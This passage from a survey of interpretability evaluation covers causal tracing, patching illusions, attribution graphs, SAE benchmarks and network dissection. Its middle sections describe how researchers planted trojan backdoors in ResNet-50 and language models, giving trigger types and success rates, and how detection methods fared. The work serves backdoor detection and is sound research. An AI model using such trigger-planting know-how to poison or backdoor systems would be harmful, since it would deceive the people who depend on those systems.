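In their causal tracing experiments, Meng's team restored several neighboring layers together and found the largest average effects in early to middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They then built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer to replace a fact with a false one. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the tracing had found where the facts were stored.

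Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 individual facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. If editing works because it targets the stored fact, the two should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

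One reason for the low figure is that the edits rarely failed. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. Such uniform success also means that an edit working at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. They found a clearer relationship only when they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, and even then the tracing results were not useful for choosing a layer.

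This affects the weight-editing test that *Zoom In* proposed, but doesn't refute it. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to start with an explanation and use it to predict what a given edit would do, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. ROME instead starts with a desired answer and calculates whatever weight change will produce it.

### Patching along a single direction

A head or a layer carries many features at once, so researchers also patch individual directions. With a direction $v$ of length 1, the patch moves the activation for prompt B along $v$ until it matches prompt A:

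$$x_B^{\text{patched}}=x_B+(v\cdot x_A-v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can change the answer even when the model does not use $v$ to represent the feature. For example, a layer might output two numbers. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would change the answer if its value changed, but it is 0 for both prompts. The activations are therefore (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, and replacing one with the other does not change the output.

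Now patch along the diagonal, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The projections are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so they differ by $\sqrt2$, and the patched activation is

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the answer changes. The patch switched on a normally inactive pathway through a difference that otherwise has no effect on the model's output. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the diagonal represents the feature.

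This is a practical risk because a popular method, distributed alignment search, finds directions by training them to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues used it on the task with two names and found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, and they consider patches there less prone to the problem. They showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit. This could explain what Hase and colleagues observed, since an edit can create a new route to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

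One defense is that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, so the patch reveals a mechanism instead of creating one. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because such directions should exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that share a feature. According to Méloux and colleagues, whose paper is discussed below, researchers who use alignment search argued that their directions still let them predict and control the model. Being able to predict and control the model is a reasonable standard for someone who wants control, but it does not show that the explanation describes what the model does without intervention.

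### Testing a whole hypothesis

Faithfulness tests whether a set of components is enough to do a task, but not whether researchers have correctly explained what each component computes. Two stricter methods test those explanations.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test hypotheses about what each part of a network computes. If a hypothesis is right, certain inputs should be interchangeable for a given part, so swapping that part's activations between those inputs should not hurt the model's performance. The researcher makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows, throughout the network, and measures how much of that performance remains.

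Wang and colleagues tried a smaller experiment with the same logic. They believed that the heads which detect a repeated name pass on its position, not the name itself. When they patched in activations from sentences with different names in the same positions, the logit difference hardly changed. When they patched in altered positions, it fell nearly as far as when they disrupted the heads that receive the signal. Causal scrubbing tests every part of a hypothesis this way at once, but Miller and colleagues note that it is often impractical. It treats each path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A hypothesis that allows few swaps also leaves most of the network's activity unchanged, so its score has little room to fall. A high score therefore has to be weighed against how much the hypothesis rules out.

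Causal abstraction, a framework from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, compares a network with an explicit algorithm. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by computing $S=a+b$ and then $S+c$, and a researcher thinks certain activations in the network hold $S$. On the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 3 and 9. Putting the second value of $S$ into the first calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies those activations from the network's second run into its first and checks whether the network also answers 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) credits the framework with giving the various kinds of patching a common theoretical basis.

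More than one explanation can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave perfect answers without the rest of the network. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent ways to label its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 places with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

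As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for models that must use their capacity efficiently, but the benefit leveled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

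Nobody can do this kind of search in a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown. Some of the variety may also be superficial. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, discovery methods recover circuits that differ in structure but implement the same computation. That would reassure anyone who cares more about the algorithm than its location, but it doesn't apply to the XOR result, where the algorithms themselves differed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) finds that the field has no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable, and suggests that statisticians could help by defining something like the "variance explained" by a circuit.

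### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and finding the circuit for names took a lot of manual work. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace a single response through thousands of smaller parts. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance to 1990s work that extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks.

The method depends on a replacement model. The researchers train a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of reconstructing a layer's activations, it predicts the outputs of the MLP layers from a sparse set of latents, each of which reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones. For a given prompt, they substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. They also add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder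 gets wrong. With all this fixed, each latent affects later ones in a simple, additive way. The connection from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the routes between them. A latent with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 therefore adds 1.5 to the input of the next one. The researchers discard the weakest connections and group latents with related meanings.

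In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, latents for Dallas led to latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, because changing only that step changed the answer as the graph predicted.

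Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show that a head moved information but not why it attended to that word. For the names task, a graph would therefore omit the central mechanism, which is what keeps the name movers from attending to John. The error terms stand for computation that the transcoder did not capture. Each graph covers only one prompt, and the researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They tested groups of latents rather than every connection, so a successful intervention is stronger evidence for a graph's main steps than for its details.

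### Circuits in vision transformers

Researchers have since brought replacement models back to images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the source of the curve circuit mentioned earlier, trains SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three image transformers and links the latents of neighboring layers. It estimates the importance of a connection from latent $u$ to latent $d$ as

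$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the score for a class and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. If the class score rises by 0.5 for each unit of $d$, $d$ rises by 2 for each unit of $u$, and $u$ is 3 above its median, the importance is 3. Starting from the latents that matter most in the last layer, the method repeatedly selects the most important ones in the layer before.

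An image enters the model as hundreds of patches, while prompts in circuit studies usually have only a handful of tokens. To keep the circuits readable, the researchers averaged each latent over all the patches, which removes information about where in the image anything happened. They also had to correct the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers.

They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet pictures and ran the same tests on random circuits. Each figure is a percentage that combines results for circuits of different sizes:

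| Test | Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the circuit alone | Random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| | Discovered | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Performance lost without the circuit | Random | 78.1 | 90.1 | 84.4 |
| | Discovered | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Fall in later latents after removing earlier ones | Random | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |
| | Discovered | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |

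Removing a discovered circuit destroys almost all of the model's performance, but removing a random one destroys 78% to 90% of it, so that test is nearly uninformative. The other two tests clearly distinguish discovered circuits from random ones. The last test is valuable because it checks the links inside the circuit as well as the final answer.

The faithfulness scores also depend on the search method. Correcting the gradients raised ViT's score from 74.2% to 94.1% with the same model and latents. The researchers capped individual scores at 100%, on the grounds that a circuit shouldn't outperform the model it explains. The cap keeps scores above 100% from inflating the average, but it also hides how often they occur, and Miller and colleagues had treated them as a warning sign.

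To remove a latent, the researchers set it to its median over the whole dataset instead of copying its value from a matching picture. This shows that the latent matters for the class, but it doesn't identify which property of the picture the latent carries, whereas the Colosseum prompt does identify the property for landmarks. To identify it here, the researchers would need pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect.

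## Models and data with planted answers

Nobody knows the true circuit for the names task in GPT-2, so Wang and colleagues could only check theirs against the model's behavior. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a mechanism or a flaw in a model and checking whether a method finds it. This is the most direct test, because the right answer doesn't depend on what looks meaningful to a person or on which kind of ablation the researchers prefer.

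A method that passes a test with a planted answer may still fail on a naturally trained model, because planting can leave an unusually strong or tidy trace that makes the answer too easy to find. The planted answer can also differ from what the model actually uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticizes several tests on tabular data for defining the important inputs independently of the model. Suppose researchers label pictures by shape, but every square in the training set is also red. The network may learn to use color, and a method that correctly identifies color would then get a lower score.

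### Trojans in an image classifier

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that makes a network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training images and training it for two more passes through the data. One of them made the network often classify photographs containing a fork as cicadas. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

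| Type | Trigger | Images altered | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted in, such as a smiley emoji | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph, such as a fork | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on one class. A strawberry patch, for example, turned red wolves into geese.

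The researchers compared nine methods that produce images of whatever pushes the network toward the wrong class. For each trojan, people saw the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The study had ten groups of 100 people, one for each method and one that saw the images from all nine methods together.

No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none succeeded with style triggers. Most of the best methods searched for a patch that fools the network when pasted into other photographs. The version of feature visualization from *Feature Visualization* (2017) was unsuccessful, but one that draws the image with a small network was among the best methods when applied to the output unit for the wrong class. Visualizing units inside the network helped less. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because a trigger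 usually activates a pattern across many internal units, which also respond to much that is unrelated to the trojan.

They gave 16 saliency methods the easier task of highlighting a patch trigger in a picture that contained it. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, the baseline that had produced convincing maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

Twelve trojans are a small sample, and the multiple-choice format may have affected the scores. Casper and colleagues also warn that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so real bugs may be much harder to find.

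### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same network. One challenge was to beat the best earlier score, 49%. That score means people recognized about 42% of the triggers, or (0.49 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125), if they guessed evenly among the eight options whenever they did not recognize one. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with an image generator that produces patches.

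The other challenge was to identify, by any means, four secret natural-feature triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entries made 20 guesses, 15 of them right, counting "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot". The wrong guesses included a white dog for the chair and a Christmas tree for the potted plant. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson found all four.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, can test any concept that a person can name. It converts CLIP's representation of a word such as "carrot" into a direction $v$ in the classifier's activation space. It then calculates how fast the score $S$ for a class changes as the activations $h$ move in that direction:

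$$\text{sensitivity}=v\cdot\nabla_h S$$

A concept counts as suspect if the altered network is sensitive to it and a clean ImageNet network is not. Yun's team also compared the altered network with a clean one, looking for classes that only the altered one confused. This is a sensible way to find a trojan, but the success is less relevant to natural flaws. If a network learned a flaw from its ordinary training data, there is no clean version to compare it with, and another network trained on the same data may well have the same flaw.

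Researchers have now found each patch and natural-feature trigger with more than one method. Casper and colleagues say style triggers are still hard to find, either because current methods can't reveal them or because people can't recognize them in the images.

### Cues that the user doesn't know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious cues in X-rays and dog photographs. Such cues predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. The cues were a hospital tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background, and each marked one class.

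They first checked that the network relied on the cue. They took images that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to the marked class. If a tag changes the prediction for 180 of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.9. They counted a network as reliant above 0.85 and as normal below 0.1. They then made three comparisons:

- When the cue is in the image, does the explanation of a reliant network point to it?
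- When the cue is absent, does the explanation of a reliant network differ from that of a normal one? If not, a user who has never seen the cue gets no warning.
- When the cue is in the image, does the explanation of a normal network wrongly suggest that it relies on the cue?

Saliency methods and TCAV, which measures sensitivity to a user-supplied concept, could confirm that a network relied on a tag or stripes if the user already suspected it. They were less effective for blur. When the cue was absent, no method conclusively revealed the problem. Saliency methods also raised false alarms about normal networks.

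In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. None of the explanations helped those who had not been told about possible cues. Among those who had been told, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

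Saliency methods were at a disadvantage because a saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Feature visualization and other methods that generate images can sometimes find a flaw without an example of it, as the trojan results show.

### Vision tests from 2026

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adds a shortcut: a colored patch, a matching background or an overall tint. The shortcut indicates the correct class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, where chance would be 10% because there are ten classes. Researchers can therefore test a method on both weak and strong shortcuts, which matters because Casper and colleagues suspected that trojans are too strong. The dataset also records which pixels belong to the clothing.

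*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses artificial images with 3 classes, 16 abstract concepts and 6 known rules. Four of the concepts appear in the images but don't affect the class, so researchers can check whether a method's explanations include irrelevant concepts. The researchers labeled the images using the rules, but a network could reach the same labels in another way.

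*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) deals with this problem by measuring the model's behavior. Its synthetic images differ in one of eight simple ways, such as red or green, left or right, or one shape or many. The researchers compare the importance their method assigns to each concept with the concept's measured causal effect.

Researchers have also planted flaws in newer architectures. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that earlier techniques usually searched for a set of backdoor neurons. That makes less sense in a transformer, where a feature may not correspond to a single neuron. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate data for concept bottleneck models, which first detect named concepts and then predict from those alone. Because researchers control the concepts and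 the quality of the labels, they can tell whether a failure comes from the model's design or from its data.

### Programs compiled into transformers

For language models, researchers have more often planted mechanisms. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

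| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An MLP layer computes the first row of numbers, and an attention head averages those numbers to get the second row. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold one row each. A researcher can therefore check an explanation of this transformer against every step of the program.

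Compiled models differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The compressed models dropped unneeded features and stored less important ones in superposition. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover programs from compiled weights. It reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. But it was trained on other Tracr models, so its success mainly shows how regular compiled weights are.

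In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to follow a known circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the transformer. During training, they swapped activations between inputs, made the same swap in the program, and penalized any difference in the results. The transformer could still do some of the computation outside the circuit, so they also swapped activations there and penalized any change in the answer.

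The benchmark has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the names circuit. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained transformers than the weights Tracr produces. ACDC, which removes connections and keeps those that matter, performed best on the 16 main models. It clearly beat an older method, subnetwork probing, although the two had looked about equally good on circuits found by hand.

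Edge attribution patching, or EAP, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching them all. The basic version did poorly, but EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, perhaps because they had trained the models to follow the circuit perfectly. The basic version's failure may therefore be a side effect of how the circuits were planted.

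The planted circuits are not quite certain either. When the researchers replaced activations with averages, only the parts inside the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros instead, parts outside it mattered too. They point out that many researchers already consider using zeros unreliable.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined one planted circuit with tests on four ordinary language models. In the first of the benchmark's two tracks, methods rank connections by importance. For the planted circuit, the score (AUROC) is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. For ordinary models there is no true circuit to compare with, so the researchers measure faithfulness. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections, and 1 means that it matches the full model, the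 score is

$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(k)\rvert\,dk$$

A score of 0 is perfect. These are results for the names task:

| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 |
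| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

A high score in one column doesn't guarantee a high score in the other. Patching each connection gave the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because this method is slow, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several. EAP with average activations came second on the planted circuit but was much less faithful on GPT-2. One planted circuit isn't enough to show which column is the better guide. Across all the models and tasks, the inputs version of EAP-IG did best.

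The second track tests whether methods can find a variable inside a model. The ground truth here is a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. For example, the researchers hypothesize that a model adding 17 and 25 stores the carried 1. If so, replacing that 1 with the 0 the model stores for 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to produce such changes, did best. SAE latents were no better than single dimensions of the model's activations. For the variable that stores a city's continent in Gemma 2 2B, success averaged 75% across layers for alignment search, 66% for selected dimensions and 64% for selected SAE latents. Alignment search has an advantage because it trains on the hypothesis itself, and Makelov and colleagues had shown that it can find directions the model doesn't normally use.

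No method found convincing evidence of the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues say the models may not have such a variable, or may represent it in a form that these methods can't find. Planting the variable would have ruled out the first possibility.

Later entrants improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) attributes the gains on circuits to combining several methods and filtering out unstable components, and the gains on variables to methods that can find non-linear representations.

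### A dictionary with 16,384 known features

Researchers can test SAEs on activations generated without a language model, as Korznikov and colleagues did using independent features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and makes them more realistic. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features form trees in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. A feature's children exclude one another, so an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. On average, 34 features are active at a time.

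The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models are probably also smaller than the number of features. The researchers match each latent to its closest feature and compare when the two are active. Their score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Its training requires the first few latents to give a reasonable reconstruction on their own, which encourages them to learn general features. Probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.980 precision and 0.968 recall, for an F1 of 0.974, so the information was available.

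Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved and recovery got worse. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features. This is strong evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction, because the researchers could vary the overlap while checking the results against the true features.

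Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs' failures on language models can't all be due to features that aren't simple directions, since SAEs also fail on this benchmark, where every feature is a simple direction. This is right, though part of the failure on the benchmark comes from having one latent for every four features. The benchmark can't test how SAEs handle structures like the loop that Fel and colleagues found for curves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for a realistic version, and that real networks may contain phenomena they haven't thought to include.

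### Auditing the SAE metrics

SAEBench scores SAEs on language models, where the true features are unknown. In his audit, Chanin used three tests to find out whether its metrics measure quality. Two of the metrics need explaining:

- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more this damages that probe than the others.
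- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin measured noise by running every metric five times on one SAE, as described earlier for automated interpretability. He calculated that two single scores must differ by at least about $3.93s$, where $s$ is the metric's standard deviation across the five runs, for the difference to be unlikely to be noise.

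| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

To check the metrics, he trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their scores with how closely their latents matched the true features. Probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for tasks involving features that the SAEs could be expected to learn. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting, with 10 latents removed. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting and −0.64 with 500 latents removed. Even at the standard setting, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained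 ones.

Chanin last tested whether metrics can tell SAEs apart as they train. He saved copies of four very different SAEs during training on Gemma 2 2B. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. SCR also fell at its standard setting for two of the four. He then trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 metric variants reliably told them apart. Many of the others ranked a different SAE first in each of the three training runs.

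Four of the seven measures test reconstruction, which can improve without better features, as the Matching Pursuit result shows. The other three are two versions of probing and a test of whether latents can be used to change a single fact without affecting related ones. Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability against known features because artificial activations have no text for a language model to explain.

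He recommends dropping TPP and SCR. The case against them is strong because they failed more than one test. The ranking of the better metrics is less certain, since the training test used one language model and at most three seeds.

### Realism, cost and resemblance

The trojans are in a full-sized classifier trained on real photographs, but the researchers know only the trigger and the wrong answer, not how the network connects them. InterpBench provides the whole circuit, but its model of the names task is small, with six layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. The vision tests therefore better show whether a method can find a flaw in a realistic network, and the language tests better show whether it can recover a mechanism.

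The language tests are easier to repeat. An InterpBench model usually takes one to eight hours to train on a single GPU, and a SynthSAEBench dictionary takes 15 to 20 minutes. A computer can then score the results. Casper and colleagues needed a thousand participants, and CLIP was less accurate and less consistent when they tried it as a substitute.

Spurious cues are the planted flaws that most resemble what networks learn naturally. Adebayo and colleagues cite an image classifier for hip fractures that learned to rely on the type of scanner. Natural-feature trojans are also fairly plausible, since a network trained on ImageNet already associates forks with food. There is no comparable evidence that language models learn circuits as neat as Tracr's.

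Trojan research has also moved from vision to language. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists competitions at NeurIPS in 2022 and ICLR in 2023 that used only image classifiers, and a longer series from 2020 to 2024 that also included language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses SAEs to separate latents that detect a trigger from those that produce the behavior, because finding a trojan and removing it can require different latents. A later section covers language models that researchers have trained to have hidden objectives.

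In a 2023 competition on language models, participants had to recover planted triggers from the outputs those triggers caused. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that finding some text that produced the output was much easier than finding the planted text. The models also responded to unplanted triggers, which participants had difficulty telling apart from the planted ones. A test that recognizes only planted triggers will count an unplanted one as a mistake, even though the model does respond to it.

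## Annotated images and controlled edits

Researchers have to build a network or a dataset around an answer to plant it. Answers are easier to get from ordinary photographs, because people can label what each one shows, down to single pixels, and software can now change one detail while leaving the rest mostly alone. These labels and edits are the main reason to think that vision gives cleaner ground truth than language. Chiaburu and colleagues found that common SAE metrics disagree with one another, and they support calls for more evaluation of this kind.

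### Labeled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each unit of an image network as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing. They merged several labeled image collections into one, Broden, with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colors. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

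For each unit $k$, they found the activation level that only 0.5% of positions in the dataset exceed. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of picture $x$ and kept the region above that level, $M_k(x)$. They then compared it with $L_c(x)$, the region labeled with concept $c$, by intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x \lvert M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)\rvert}{\sum_x \lvert M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)\rvert}$$

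If the unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the labeled regions cover 200, and 60 pixels belong to both, the union is 240 pixels and the score is 60/240, or 0.25. A unit counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

This threshold is low because a unit's regions are small by design. The union is at least as large as the concept, so a concept that covers 5% of all positions can't score much above 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, however well the unit fits it. A unit for a color that covers more than about an eighth of the dataset can't reach 0.04. The score depends on how much of the dataset a concept covers, and it measures only a unit's strongest activations. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

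As a control, they also took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places and mixed them with a random rotation. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer could undo it, but 80% fewer concepts had a matching unit afterward. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had compared units with random directions by eye. Counting the matched concepts didn't depend on what looked meaningful to a viewer, so it is stronger evidence that single units in such a layer match concepts more often than random directions do.

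The method can find only concepts in its vocabulary. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels that people had written for those layers. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early units detect, and none for a curve at a particular angle. The method also pairs single units with single concepts. If a network spreads a concept over several units, each scores low, and a unit that responds to two concepts keeps only one label.

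### Several latents for one attribute

Klotz and colleagues adapted the idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and dropped the restriction to one latent per concept. They used CUB, which contains bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs on the single vector that CLIP or DINOv2 produces for a whole image, so their method tests whether a latent activates on the right images but can't test whether it responds to the right part of each image.

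Their procedure first picks the latent that best fits an attribute's labels. It then sets aside the images that latent covers and looks for the latent that best fits the rest. The chosen latents form a group, which counts as on if any member is on. The search stops when adding another latent would not raise the group's F1 score, or when the group reaches a size limit, normally three latents.

Suppose ten images show a striped belly, and one latent is on for six of them and for no other image. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6:

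$$F_1=\frac{2\times 1\times 0.6}{1+0.6}=0.75$$

A second latent is on for three of the remaining four, again with no false alarms. Together they cover nine of the ten:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 1\times 0.9}{1+0.9}\approx 0.95$$

Allowing only one latent per attribute would make this SAE seem much worse than it is. Klotz and colleagues recommend weighting precision more than recall when choosing latents, because adding another latent can recover missed cases but can't remove false positives.

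Because of the same rule, the method can handle an attribute that an SAE has split into cases, such as striped bellies on different kinds of bird, but not one that it has split into components. Klotz and colleagues give the example of an SAE with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Neither latent alone matches "striped belly", and a group that is on whenever either latent is on would also be on for striped wings and plain bellies. The method would have to require both latents to be on at once.

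Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did for all four SAE designs tested. Simple classifiers trained directly on CLIP's vectors did much better than every SAE, so CLIP represents more of the attributes than the latents separate.

### Editing one attribute

A latent can match a label for the wrong reason. One latent that matched COCO's "sports ball" label responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect.

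For the bird pairs, synCUB, they gave the image editor Flux2 a photograph of a bird and a reference photograph showing the desired attribute, and told it to change only that attribute. For the scene pairs, synCOCO, they had Flux2 remove every instance of one kind of object. They did not add objects, because the results often looked unrealistic. After checking, they kept 2,933 bird pairs covering 43 attributes and 2,534 scene pairs covering 79 kinds of object.

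Their TAPAScore measures whether the matched latents respond in the right direction. For each pair, $\delta_{\text{add}}$ is 1 if the group for the new attribute switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute that the edit replaced. Averaged over all pairs, the score is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\overline{\delta_{\text{add}}}-\overline{\delta_{\text{rem}}}$$

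Suppose 100 edits turn solid bellies into striped ones. The "striped" group switches on in 60 pairs and never switches off, while the "solid" group switches off in 50 and on in 10. The averages are 0.6 and −0.4, so the score is 1 out of a possible 2. The scene edits only remove things, so their highest possible score is 1, and scores on the two sets are not comparable.

Klotz and colleagues then repeated the measurements on an untrained SAE and on random activations. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero in both cases, on birds and on scenes, and the matching score also dropped clearly. Three metrics from earlier work did worse:

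- The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, hardly changed.
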